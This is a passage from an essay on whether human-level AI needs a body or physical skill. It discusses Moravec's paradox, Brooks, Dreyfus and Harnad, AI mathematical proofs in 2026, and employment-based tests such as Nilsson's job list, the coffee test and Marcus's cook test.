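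The middle layer made Allen wander. About every ten seconds it picked a random direction and combined it with the push from nearby obstacles. The result replaced the bottom layer's command to the wheels, while the stopping reflex kept working. The top layer detected distant places and guided Allen toward them. It couldn't steer the robot directly, because the obstacle layer might push Allen off course at any moment, so it tracked where the robot had actually gone and corrected the heading.

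To an observer, Allen appeared to be crossing a room to get somewhere and steering around the chairs, though no part of it held a plan for doing so. A later robot, Herbert, wandered through offices and took empty drink cans from people's desks. The part of Herbert that spotted a can drove the robot up to it but sent no message to the arm. The arm's programs began to search when they detected that the wheels had stopped. The hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. Herbert could therefore take a can from a person without having to predict that one would be offered. Brooks's slogan for this approach was "the world is its own best model".

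Brooks took the idea further in his essay "Intelligence without Representation". In his words, "to a large extent the state of the world determines the action" (quoted in Jordanous's *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, 2020). He thought that nearly all behaviour works like this and that researchers would misunderstand the small remainder until they understood the rest.

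Moravec thought perception and movement were hard because they need enormous computing power, but Brooks's robots needed very little. Two of them, toy cars called Tom and Jerry, avoided obstacles, wandered and chased moving objects using a three-layer program that fitted on a single chip with 256 logic gates. The two accounts are compatible if Brooks's robots had only the abilities of insects, the level at which Moravec placed the robots of the time. In that case, nobody had yet shown that Brooks's method would work on anything like a human hand. Brooks admitted that both he and his opponents had only "vague hopes" that their methods would generalise, and he listed combining more than about a dozen behaviours as an unsolved problem.

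In "Elephants Don't Play Chess", Rodney Brooks responded to the complaint that robots built around sensing and moving can't reason. He wrote that it would be unfair to say an elephant has no intelligence worth studying because it doesn't play chess. This is a good defence of his research programme, but it is less useful for measuring progress toward human-level AI, since an elephant isn't at human level either.

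### The brain as a body controller

J. Storrs Hall made the evolutionary argument more specific in the Foresight Institute's *Is Robo Habilis a gateway to Intelligence?* (2009). He wrote that the brain evolved as a body controller. Evolution usually copies a structure that works and adapts the copy to a new task, so each step from insects through reptiles and mammals to primates added better control, planning and learning to what was already there. Hall compared conscious thought to a company's head office, which sees only summaries of what happens on the factory floor. In this comparison, early AI researchers had built a company with a board of directors but no factories.

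Other researchers had asked Hall whether a blind paraplegic is still intelligent. Hall said yes, because the person's brain still contains the machinery that evolved for the control he has lost. The same answer could cover the children with spinal muscular atrophy who reason well. But this makes Hall's claim hard to test on patients whose damage is outside the brain, because he can always say the machinery is intact. Patients with damage to the machinery itself provide a more informative test, and the reasoning problems of Schmahmann and Sherman's cerebellar patients give Hall some support.

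Hall thought intelligence could be reached without a body, but that working with robots was probably the easiest route because robots would expose what researchers had overlooked. He also thought a mind built this way was more likely to mean what people mean by the same words. The stronger claim, that thought can't arise without a body, needs a separate argument.

Tim Tyler, whose comment Hall was answering, thought that intelligence had nothing to do with robot controllers and that it was wrong to penalise a mind for having a bad body. He suggested checking whether a person operating the same robot remotely could make coffee with it. If not, the machine's failure shouldn't count against its intelligence. When a robot can do a chore under remote control but not by itself, its body is good enough and it lacks the necessary control. Tyler added that a person has had decades of practice in a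 body, so a new machine may fail from inexperience.

*Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador et al., 2023) builds on the evolutionary argument by proposing an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to deal with the physical world as skilfully as the living one. Unlike Turing's game, this test compares the machine with an animal, such as a rat, on abilities that all animals share and have inherited from more than 500 million years of evolution. The test is meant to guide research, and a machine could pass it without doing anything distinctively human. Its value as a measure of progress toward human-level AI therefore depends on whether the shared abilities are the hard part of intelligence.

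### Does an older skill have to be harder for a machine?

The age of a skill shows how long natural selection could have been improving it, but not how hard it is to engineer. Erdil, who defends an amended version of the paradox, thinks Moravec's explanation is inadequate for this reason. Basic communication is very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. His explanation is that communicating well gives an animal little advantage when the rest of its species communicates badly, so selection had little effect on this skill until human culture began to develop quickly. In his version, a skill will be hard for machines if it is old and has also mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction. Even then, he notes, a long history makes a skill harder to match only if there was room for improvement the whole time, which there would not be if evolution found the best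 design early.

Erdil also challenges the claim in *Mind Children* that a billion years of evolutionary experience is encoded in the brain's sensory and motor regions. The brain has around 100 trillion connections between neurons, but the human genome has only about 3 billion base pairs, so genes can't specify most of those connections. On his account, people inherit the brain's general layout, a method of learning and some instincts, and each child has to learn the rest. An engineer who wants to match a toddler would therefore have to find a learning method as good as the toddler's, but wouldn't need to recreate a billion years of experience.

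How long ago a skill evolved doesn't by itself explain why robots can already sprint but still can't do a whole load of laundry. By Brooks's dates, vertebrates have been moving around for 550 million years, while people's skill with tools is far more recent, so age alone would suggest that running is much harder for robots than sorting clothes. A defender of the age argument could say that hands have been under especially strong selection, or that laundry also requires sight, touch and common sense. Either answer may be right, but both rely on something other than age. So do explanations unrelated to evolution, such as a shortage of recorded hand movements for robots to learn from.

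Vision, one of Moravec's main examples of a hard, ancient skill, is a similar case. Around 2012 and 2013, AI became much better at recognising objects through deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. As Narayanan points out, the main scientific ideas behind deep learning dated from the 1980s, before *Mind Children* appeared. The missing piece was the use of graphics chips to run it. This supports Moravec's belief that progress in perception depended on more powerful computers. It also means that vision's half a billion years of evolution did not indicate how quickly researchers would make progress once they had those computers.

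### Picking the examples

Narayanan's main objection is that nobody has tested the paradox. A proper test would take a sample of all tasks and compare how hard each is for people and for machines. Many tasks are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is or playing tic-tac-toe. Many others are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered ancient scripts. AI researchers seldom discuss either kind, because the easy tasks are boring and the hard ones seem hopeless. They discuss tasks that are hard for people or machines but not both, which makes human difficulty and machine difficulty look like opposites. *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* likewise attributes the paradox to judging by whatever examples come to mind most easily.

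This is a convincing objection to the popular version of the paradox, in which whatever is hard for people is easy for computers. Moravec's original comparison was narrower. He contrasted formal reasoning with perception and movement, and researchers did not choose those examples after seeing the results. In the 1960s they expected the work on computer vision to take a summer. Selective memory can't explain why that prediction was so wrong, although one bad prediction doesn't establish a law.

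Erdil drew his own predictions from the paradox in December 2024. He reasoned that strong selection for an ability leaves people with similar amounts of it, and that people then mistake the ability for an easy one. He expected machines to catch up sooner in abilities where the best people are far better than the average, such as mathematics. He predicted that AI would automate the abstract parts of mathematics and software engineering early, and the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons later. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 fits this order, but it is only modest support, because Erdil also took into account how much training data each task had, and AI was already improving quickly at mathematics when he wrote.

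Narayanan doubts that reasoning is easy for machines. In January 2026 he wrote that AI was still far from replacing human expertise in open-ended fields such as law and scientific research. He suggested that machines do well when their answers can be checked immediately, as in chess, and poorly otherwise. AI has since improved a lot at mathematics, which weakens his general pessimism about reasoning more than it weakens his explanation, because a computer can check a proof written in Lean.

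### How much computation reasoning needs

An older wording of the paradox says that reasoning takes very little computation, while perception and movement take an enormous amount. The programs Moravec knew made this plausible. In 1996 a theorem prover called EQP proved a conjecture by Herbert Robbins that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, executing about 1.5 × 10^14 instructions. By Moravec's estimate, a human brain does that much computation in a second and a half.

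The claim that reasoning needs little computation is plainly false for the models that lead in mathematics today, which are very different from EQP. Erdil multiplied the brain's 10^14 to 10^16 operations per second by the roughly one billion seconds in the first 30 years of life, which gives 10^23 to 10^25 operations for a person's education. He judged that the leading AI systems of late 2024 already used more computation than the brain, both in training and in operation. The reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 use additional computation for each answer because they first write out long chains of intermediate steps.

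The best reply is that a system may use far more computation than the task requires. A general model also uses computation for its knowledge of cookery, law and French, and better algorithms might do the same mathematics with much less. EQP shows that a little computation can be enough when people have already stated the problem in a form that suits the machine. But this makes the older wording much weaker, because it then holds only for narrow problems that someone has carefully prepared, and a person's ability to reason includes working out what the problem is.

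Even a correct count of operations wouldn't settle which part of intelligence is larger. A weather forecast takes far more arithmetic than a chess move, but nobody concludes that it takes more intelligence. Years of evolution and volume of brain tissue also measure what went into producing an ability, not how much it matters. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) uses the paradox to argue that people specialize in surviving in the physical world and mistake this specialty for general intelligence. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) holds that something could be intelligent without any knowledge of the physical world. Both may be right about intelligence in general, but a human-level machine has to match people, and a machine that didn't know a full cup spills when it tips would lack something that nearly every person has.

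## The view that a mind needs a body to become intelligent

J. Storrs Hall thought working with robots was the easiest route to intelligence. Some philosophers and AI researchers think a body is necessary, because nothing can reach human-level thought unless it has sensed the world and acted in it.

The claim that a mind needs a body to become intelligent is different from the claim that physical skill is part of intelligence. Suppose an accident paralyses a forty-year-old woman. She has lost some intelligence if physical skill is part of it, but none if intelligence only requires having learned through a body, because she has already spent forty years doing so. A language model trained on text has never learned that way. If such learning is necessary, the model should reach a limit that more text won't remove, and the claim can be tested when its supporters specify that limit.

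### Dreyfus on bodily know-how

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known case for the claim in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), when most AI programs applied explicit rules to explicit facts. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, expected engineers to automate a flexible central nervous system long before they could build comparably flexible senses, hands and legs. Dreyfus argued that if logical, detached thinking grows out of bodily skill and relies on its guidance, nobody can automate the thinking before the skill.

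He began with perception, arguing that what people take an object to be affects how they see its parts, so they don't recognise it by checking off a list of its features. A haze on an apple looks like dust to someone who thinks the apple is wax, and like moisture to someone who thinks it is fresh. Someone who reaches for water and gets milk by mistake tastes neither until they guess what is in the glass. Listeners hear the same sound waves as different speech sounds, depending on the meaning they expect.

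Following the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, Dreyfus held that these expectations belong to the body. To learn to feel silk, a person has to learn how to move the hand and what to expect as it moves. Such an expectation can be useful even when it is vague. For example, someone looking at the front of a house expects it to have some sort of back. The expectation also carries over from one part of the body to another, so a person can recognise a rough surface with a hand, a foot or even a glance. Dreyfus thought that a computer would have to do this by comparing explicit lists of features, and that the lists would never end.

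He therefore predicted that digital computers running such programs would fail at complex pattern recognition. One of his main examples was a machine that could take dictation. The speech recognisers of the time could distinguish 20 to 100 sound patterns and became unreliable beyond that. He thought adding wheels and a mechanical arm would not help, because calculating where an arm should go is not the same as having a body. He allowed that an artificial agent might succeed if its parts were enough like a person's. In *Mind Over Machine* (1986), he and his brother added that a machine with humanlike intelligence would need a body and a social upbringing more or less like ours.

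Phones can now transcribe speech from unfamiliar speakers. The software learns from recordings and text, and it uses the surrounding words to decide between similar sounds. Dreyfus was right that context matters and that lists of features would not be enough, but speech recognition has disproved his claim that the kind of processing required was "possible only for embodied beings". His defenders can fairly say that he was attacking rule-based programs and that neural networks work differently. This defends his criticism of rules, but a neural network that transcribes speech has no body either, so his claim about the body is still wrong.

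Simon thought machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, and he was badly wrong about the timing. So far, he has been right that flexible reasoning would come before flexible manual skill.

### The symbol grounding problem

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990) asked how a machine's words could mean anything to the machine. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese, so that every definition leads to more unknown characters. A person who already speaks another language might eventually manage it, as code-breakers do, by drawing on that language and on knowledge of the world. Harnad thought it was impossible for someone learning a first language, even with all of Chinese literature to read. He considered a program that handles symbols purely by their shape to be in the same position,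 with its output meaningful only to the people who read it.

His proposed solution builds meaning up from the senses:

1. A system forms internal copies of what reaches its senses, such as the shapes that horses cast on the retina. By comparing these copies, it can tell how alike two horses are.
2. It learns which features reliably separate horses from mules, donkeys and everything else, and it attaches the name "horse" to them.
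3. It combines names that it has grounded in this way. If it knows "horse" and "stripes" from experience, it can learn that a zebra is a horse with stripes and recognise one at first sight.

Most words could then get their meaning from a small set of words tied directly to experience. Harnad suggested that a neural network could carry out the second step by learning from sensory images paired with names.

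This argument supports the need for senses more than the need for limbs. Harnad set motor skills aside, assuming that a similar account would cover them, and added that much of movement might not be cognitive. Developers now do something similar to his second step when they train models on captioned pictures, and a model trained on a vast number of labelled photographs can recognise a horse without ever having moved.

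Harnad has since argued that a language model needs more than pictures to connect its words to the world. In *Vector Grounding?*, he writes that any version of ChatGPT will only be able to relate words to other words as long as it is "just a wordbot". A language model that was also a robot might overcome this limit if it could learn to recognise and handle the things that its most basic words refer to.

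Harnad's 1990 paper gives an example of the mistakes an ungrounded system should make. A program might describe a scene well but not know that a telephone still exists after someone hangs up and leaves the room. Harnad expected such blunders to continue because programmers can't foresee every case. Current chatbots get the telephone case right. They still make other strange mistakes, but this doesn't show that the cause is the lack of a body.

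In a footnote, Harnad limited the problem to models of the human mind. If symbols alone produced all the performance that AI researchers wanted, he saw no reason to insist that the symbols mean anything to the machine, though he suspected that grounding would improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision. The concession is large because progress toward human-level AI depends on what a system can do. A machine could therefore be at human level and still be ungrounded in Harnad's sense.

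### The Total Turing Test

Harnad liked the reasoning behind Turing's typed game but thought the game left out too much. In *The Turing Test Is Not A Trick*, Harnad (1992) compared it to a lifelong correspondence. If letters are enough to convince us that a pen pal has a mind, it would be arbitrary to demand more after learning that the pen pal is a machine. But people can do far more than write letters, and he thought it was also arbitrary to test only that ability. His Total Turing Test requires a machine to converse and to see, recognise and handle things so much as people do that no judge could tell the difference over a lifetime. A machine with only some of these abilities would fail, just as a vehicle that can only taxi along the ground isn't an aircraft. He acknowledged in *A Machine Incarnation of an Old Philosophical Problem* that even passing the test would not prove that the machine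 had a mind.

The test as a whole measures whether a machine matches people physically and intellectually, whether or not either ability depends on the other. However, Harnad suggested that computers had failed even the pen-pal version because good conversation draws on a robot's abilities. A machine pen pal, he wrote, couldn't tell you the colour of a flower you had enclosed with your letter, or even that you had enclosed one.

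A camera solves the problem of the flower, because the machine needs a way to receive an image but doesn't need hands or a childhood spent picking flowers. As for conversation, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that judges who chatted for five minutes with both a person and GPT-4.5, a language model instructed to play a humanlike character, took the model for the human 73 percent of the time. Harnad would not accept this result, since he had already dismissed short contests meant to fool some judges some of the time, and his lifelong version of the test has not been tried.

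### Learning by acting

More recent arguments emphasize learning from the results of one's own actions. Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024), in *Position*, write that true understanding is possible only for agents that live in the world and learn by interacting with it. They call such agents the necessary next step toward AGI, with language models as one component. In their view, a model trained on a fixed collection of text learns correlations but does not understand causes. They also argue that it can't properly care about truth, and that this is the underlying reason language models make things up.

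Their main experimental evidence is a 1963 study of kittens by Richard Held and Alan Hein. One kitten walked around and turned a carousel, which carried a second kitten along. Both saw much the same things, but only the kitten that walked developed a normal ability to guide its movements by sight, for example by putting out a paw as a surface came closer. The study is good evidence that this skill depends on practice, but it did not test anything like reasoning.

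Paolo and colleagues also define embodiment very broadly. They consider anything embodied if it perceives its surroundings, acts on them, learns from them and adapts. Their example is an intelligent router that manages traffic on a telecommunications network. By that standard, a program that writes proofs and learns from a proof checker's error messages could be embodied too. This broad definition makes the claim that AGI needs embodiment much easier to accept, but the claim no longer implies that AGI needs a robot.

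Other writers conclude that AGI needs a body because of how they define AGI. If AGI must match people at everything, including construction and farming, it needs some way to act physically. This requirement comes from the physical tasks in the definition, so it leaves open whether a system without a body could learn to think.

### Proofs by systems without bodies

Mathematics is a good test of this view, because proving a major theorem is among the hardest thinking people do. Claude, the model behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, learned mainly from text and images rather than by moving a body. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the proof also covers an extension of the hypothesis to a wider family of functions.

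AI had produced other major results earlier in 2026. Williams recounts that in September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing fluids. AI also proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain zeros of the zeta function lie no more than 3/8 away from the line where Riemann expected them. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) says this weaker result had most of the consequences for number theory that a full proof would have. The title is a joke about "stochastic parrots", a dismissive name for language models from 2021, but many readers on social media took it literally.

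A defender of embodiment could answer that Claude had a partner with a body. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months, and doubts that current AI could have done it alone. Marcus was not writing about embodiment, but perhaps Alpöge's judgement of what to try next supplied something that Claude lacked. This argument is harder to make about the 377 results that OpenAI released in October. Most of them came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine report summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

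Another possible answer is that mathematics suits a machine with no understanding of its symbols. A Lean checker accepts or rejects each step by its form alone, which is how Harnad described an ungrounded program working. According to the Lean community blog, someone had to check that the formal statement really was the Riemann hypothesis, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. So people connected the symbols to their meaning, as Harnad would have expected.

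A body probably wouldn't have helped Claude make that connection, though, since nobody has ever seen or touched a zero of the zeta function. Harnad could reply that people's abstract words rest on words for things they have sensed, as "zebra" rests on "horse", and that may be how people come to understand mathematics. But the proofs show that a system can do mathematics at the highest level without first acquiring its concepts through a body.

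Explaining a proof would be better evidence of understanding than producing one that passes a checker. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to extract the ideas from the 17 million lines. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with help from Claude and two other AI systems, but the November 22 draft still relied on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove outright.

### What blind people know about colour

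Writers who think AGI needs a body sometimes compare a language model to a blind person, who knows the visible world only from what others say about it. But people blind from birth know a great deal about the visible world.

In the 1980s the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind girl called Kelli. When they told her to look up, she kept her head still and reached upward, whereas blindfolded sighted children tilted their heads back. Kelli had worked out a sensible meaning of "look" for someone who explores by touch. She also understood that other people looked with their eyes, and she would hold up an object for them to see.

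In a 2021 study, Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues compared what blind and sighted adults know about colour. The blind adults agreed less with one another about the colours of particular things, such as bananas. But they reasoned about colour much as the sighted adults did. Both groups expected two bananas to match in colour and two cars to differ, and they made similar judgements about unfamiliar objects from an imaginary island. They also gave similar explanations, such as that a car's colour depends on what its maker or buyer wanted.

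These adults had evidently learned how colour works from conversation and reading, though they had never seen it. This weakens the claim that people can understand only what they have sensed. It doesn't show that a mind could understand things without any senses, since blind people touch, hear and move, and may connect what they are told about colour to things they know in other ways.

Some children with spinal muscular atrophy type 1 reason well although they can barely move, so human reasoning can develop without much walking or handling of objects. But these children can see, hear and feel, and they grow up among people who respond to their signals.

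### Knowing about the physical world

Success in mathematics does not show that a system understands physical things. An AI system can settle a question about the equations for flowing water and still misjudge how far to tilt a jug. Marcus notes that the Riemann proof depended on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics, which he expects to be of little use in robotics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, thinks the methods behind the proof should work for anything that can be definitely tested (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Even if he is right, someone would still have to apply those methods to physical problems.

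Researchers can test physical understanding without a robot by asking questions about pictures or videos. VSI-Bench, a test released in December 2024, uses videos of indoor spaces to ask about distances, sizes, routes and the relative positions of objects. People averaged 79 percent, while the best model scored about 45 percent. AI models can change a lot in two years, so these scores are a poor guide to how the models of late 2026 would do. They do show that a system could write fluently about the objects in a room and still be bad at working out where they were.

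A similar weakness may explain why Claude models behaved worse when controlling a simulated robot than they did in writing. This result is consistent with the idea that physical understanding comes from acting, but equally consistent with the simpler explanation that the models had little training on such scenes.

Defenders of embodiment have two replies to the achievements of language models. The first is that people with bodies wrote the text the models are trained on, so the models benefit from what those people saw and handled. This is very plausible, and it may explain why language models know so much about kitchens. But it also implies that a system doesn't need a body of its own, as long as the people who wrote its training text had bodies. That text already exists, so this version of the claim doesn't identify an obstacle to AI.

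The other reply is that images, video and simulators amount to partial embodiment. A system that learns in a simulator does sense and act, because it can try something and see what happens. Images are a weaker case, because a model trained on photographs receives something like the input of the kitten that rode on the carousel, whose vision did not develop normally. If training on photographs counts as having a body, then many current models have one, and the claim that intelligence requires a body no longer predicts that they will fail at anything.

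### Which versions can still be true

Two versions of this view have proved wrong. Systems without bodies can recognise speech, which Dreyfus thought required a body, and can do mathematics at the highest human level. Anyone who still holds that all abstract thought depends on having a body would have to explain why mathematics, the most abstract subject, was among the first these systems mastered.

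The version of this view that concerns meaning has not failed, but performance can't settle it. Harnad may be right that words mean nothing to a system that has never encountered the things they refer to, but he accepts that no test of behaviour, including his own, can prove the presence of a mind. His claim matters much more for whether machines understand as people do than for whether they can match human abilities.

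The claim is most plausible for knowledge of the physical world. People learn how heavy a wet towel is, or how firmly they can squeeze a ripe tomato, mostly by picking things up. Writers seldom record such details and cameras don't capture them directly, so a system might have to learn them by handling objects itself, or from recordings made by robots or people wearing sensors. Acting may also speed up learning. Children learn to talk from far fewer words than language models do, perhaps partly because they can poke, drop and ask about things.

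Held and Hein's experiment suggests how to test this. Researchers could give two copies of a model the same text and video, then let one choose actions in a simulator while the other only watches the recordings. They could then ask both copies how cloth, liquids and stacked plates behave. If the copy that only watched answered just as well, acting would have added nothing to the other copy's understanding of such things, although the copy that watched might still be far worse at carrying the plates.

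## The view that human-level AI must cover the physical work people do

Millions of people carry plates for a living, and some writers think that is reason enough to count such work when judging progress toward human-level AI, regardless of what it shows about understanding. They think we can judge how far AI has come by checking how much of what people do machines can also do, without first settling what intelligence is or whether it includes movement.

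### The employment test

In 2005, Nils Nilsson, one of the researchers who built Shakey, proposed replacing Turing's game with an "employment test", in which AI programs have to do the jobs people ordinarily do. He would measure progress toward human-level AI by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably. Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis* quotes the proposal at length.

Nilsson took his examples from America's Job Bank, a list of more than 1,500 jobs. He picked 22 and used them again in the lecture slides of Nilsson (2008), *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*. Computer programmer, paralegal and geographer appear beside roofer's helper, dishwasher and small engine repairer. To do the manual jobs, a machine would have to carry materials up a ladder, scrub pans, loosen a rusted bolt and help a frail person out of bed. Nilsson expected some colleagues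 to complain that nobody would ever automate all of this work. He would ask them what they thought human-level AI meant, since "after all, humans do all of those things."

Nilsson later made the test a little easier. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013), he decided that machines only need to be able to do the jobs, whether or not employers use them. One reason was that many of today's jobs will probably disappear, as making buggy whips did. The change also matters for robots because they take time to build in large numbers. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that manufacturers made roughly 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with production doubling every six months. Even a robot that could do every manual job would need years to replace many workers, but that delay wouldn't count against it under the revised test.

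MIRI favoured the employment test and suggested that examiners give machines the vocational exam for each job on an agreed list, such as the written and driving exams for an American lorry driver's licence. MIRI conceded that probably no single person could pass the exams for a long list of jobs. The test therefore compares a machine with the whole workforce rather than with any one worker.

*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes Nilsson's call for general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, rather than a collection of specialised machines. In the same passage, he writes that human-level AI would make it possible to automate "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay". This standard is lower than requiring all the jobs on the list, and it counts tasks instead of jobs.

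### OpenAI's definition

OpenAI's charter also defines AGI in terms of work, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter than the employment test because the systems must do better than people, not just acceptably, but looser because they need to do so at only most of the work. The charter doesn't list jobs, give a method of counting, or mention physical work. How much physical ability the definition requires therefore depends on how much economically valuable work is physical. A system with no body could meet the definition by outperforming people at nearly everything else if less than half of that work is physical, but robots would be necessary if more than half is.

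OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a different wording, describing AGI as systems that are "generally smarter than humans", and few people would take that to cover a roofer's skills. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, restates the company's mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity but doesn't define the term.

Definitions based on usefulness are as old as the term. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes one from 1997 that required AI to be "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. This definition covers factory work, but it leaves open whether lifting and carrying require intelligence.

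### How much work is physical

In 2020, the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman used surveys of what each occupation involves to estimate that people could do 37 percent of American jobs entirely from home, and that those jobs paid 46 percent of all wages. Counting all the remaining jobs as physical would probably overstate the share of physical work, because Dingel and Neiman also ruled out working from home for other reasons, such as dealing directly with the public.

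A reader's comment on Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, gives a much lower figure, attributing more than a quarter of American GDP to industries that depend heavily on physical labour. The comment cites no source. Counting by industry is also crude, because it includes the work of a building firm's accountant but leaves out that of a bank's cleaner.

In Nilsson's sample, eight of the 22 jobs are plainly manual: housekeeping cleaner, roofer's helper, farm worker, dishwasher, home health aide, engine repairer, machine assembler, and packer. Four more (library assistant, tour guide, security guard, and shop assistant) involve a lot of walking or carrying.

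| What someone counts | Share that is physical, or may be |
|---|---|
| American GDP, by industry | More than 25% |
| Nilsson's 22 jobs, plainly manual ones only | 36% |
| Nilsson's 22 jobs, including partly physical ones | 55% |
| American wages, in jobs people can't do entirely from home | 54% |
| American jobs that people can't do entirely from home | 63% |

To meet the "most" in OpenAI's charter, a system needs more than half, and these figures fall on both sides of that line. A system that outperformed people at every job they could do from home would easily meet the definition if the GDP figure is right, but it would fall just short by wages and well short by number of jobs.

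Counting tasks instead of jobs would change the shares again. A plumber also diagnoses faults, prices jobs and sends invoices, all of which a machine could do without handling pipes. A librarian answers enquiries but also shelves books. Because so many jobs mix physical and intellectual tasks, counting whole jobs can make AI look less capable than counting tasks does.

### Coffee in a stranger's house

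The coffee test grew out of a 2007 interview in which Steve Wozniak doubted that robots would ever make coffee in a home they had never seen. Adams and colleagues turned this remark into a test with rules. The robot starts at the front door of an ordinary house or flat, where it must ring or knock, explain itself to the householder and go in once invited. It must then find the kitchen, the coffee and the equipment, make the coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. The robot may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. The householder has agreed to the visit but has no connection with the robot's makers and no special knowledge of robotics.

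The robot must not bump into people, furniture or pets, and it has to respond sensibly if it goes to the wrong door. It also has to cope with incomplete equipment. For example, a drip pot still works without its top, but a percolator doesn't.

The robot has to move through a few rooms, open cupboards, grip things and pour from an unfamiliar pot into an unfamiliar cup, none of which takes much strength or speed. Adams and colleagues thought a ten-year-old could manage it in the vast majority of homes after a week of lessons and practice. They expected a robot's main difficulty to be combining all the necessary abilities when nobody has set up the task in advance. They also thought cheating would be hard, because a programmer could store a description of every coffee maker ever sold but could not prepare the right arm movements for every kitchen.

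Adams and colleagues don't specify how many houses the robot has to visit, and it could succeed once by luck. A stricter version, which Gunz (2026) quotes in *The robot coffee test*, requires the robot to make coffee without a mistake in three unfamiliar places as complex as an ordinary home. Even this version covers only a small part of the employment test. The Foresight Institute points out that a housekeeping cleaner's job includes everything in the coffee test and more.

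### A cook in any kitchen

Gary Marcus extended the coffee test in 2022, when he predicted in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider* that in 2029 AI would still be unable to work as "a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen". Such a cook has to chop, stir, lift hot pans and get several dishes ready at the same time, using someone else's knives and stove. Marcus did not say how many dishes or kitchens would be enough, and he left the ground rules to be agreed with Musk.

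The prediction was one of five in a $100,000 bet that Marcus offered Musk. The other four concerned films, novels, computer code and mathematical proofs. Musk would win if a single system could do any three of the five tasks, so he could win without a robot that cooks.

Marcus later dropped cooking. In December 2024, he made a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, on whether AI would be able to do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. They left out physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen because they didn't want the result to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware, and because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. They still agreed that success at eight of the ten would be strong evidence that AI had become general. Their reasons for excluding cooking concern what makes a good bet, and neither implies that cooking takes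 no intelligence.

Robots have come closer to passing both the coffee test and the cook test. *Figure lâche son robot dans 30 maisons inconnues pour faire le ménage* (Lausson, 2026) describes a humanoid from the company Figure that tidied, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes it had never seen, without retraining. It succeeded 56 percent of the time. A human cleaner who failed that often would soon lose the job. *Tau Robotics humanoid robot cooks its founder a burger* (Edwards, 2026) reports that another humanoid made a burger and cleaned up afterwards in one continuous take, which the company showed at four times normal speed. This is impressive, but one burger is little evidence that the robot could cook other dishes or work in other people's kitchens. In August 2026, experts in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* expected that it would take years for such robots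 to be more widely used in homes.

### Leaving out the body as a choice about values

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that leaving physical tasks out of a definition of AGI is a choice about which tasks are valuable. They start from the word "intelligence", which both describes behaviour and approves of it. Philosophers call concepts like this, or like health, "thick". Defining intelligence means deciding which kinds of behaviour are worth having, and facts alone can't settle that. Putting the mental above the physical is one such decision, and it may influence which machines people build.

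Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are particularly puzzled that a Google DeepMind framework excludes physical tasks, because these seem no harder to define than other tasks. They are right about this. Anyone can see whether there is a cup of coffee on the table, while Marcus and Brundage need a panel of judges to decide whether a machine has written a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. But physical tasks are harder to test. Researchers can put thousands of written questions to a model overnight, while each trial of the coffee test requires a robot, a house and a willing householder. A researcher might leave out physical tasks for this reason without thinking them any less valuable.

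The argument about values applies equally to people who include physical work. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that OpenAI's definition treats work without economic value as less important. A hotel cleaner making a bed clearly counts, but it's doubtful whether a parent making a child's bed does. Nilsson's employment test has the same limitation because it counts only jobs. The objection is therefore a reason to expect supporters of either test to explain their choice, but not a reason to prefer the employment test to a test of office work.

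*The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* (Tan and Jaiswal, 2023), a paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), gives another argument against excluding physical skills. Tan and Jaiswal argue that if navigation and motor control are left to robotics because AGI is about learning, planning and reasoning, then vision and language "could be similarly stripped away", leaving only abstract thought. Early AI researchers did concentrate on abstract thought, which Tan and Jaiswal think oversimplified the problem. Even a plan for crossing a building has to allow for low ceilings and for how much weight the floor can bear.

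This is a good reply to anyone who excludes movement merely because another field studies it, but it is weaker against someone who has a rule for where to draw the line. The definition of a cognitive task used here is such a rule, because it includes perceiving and communicating but not moving a body. An economist who studies office work has a practical reason to draw the line there. The example of the building doesn't undermine the rule, since a planner can know the height of a ceiling without being able to walk under it.

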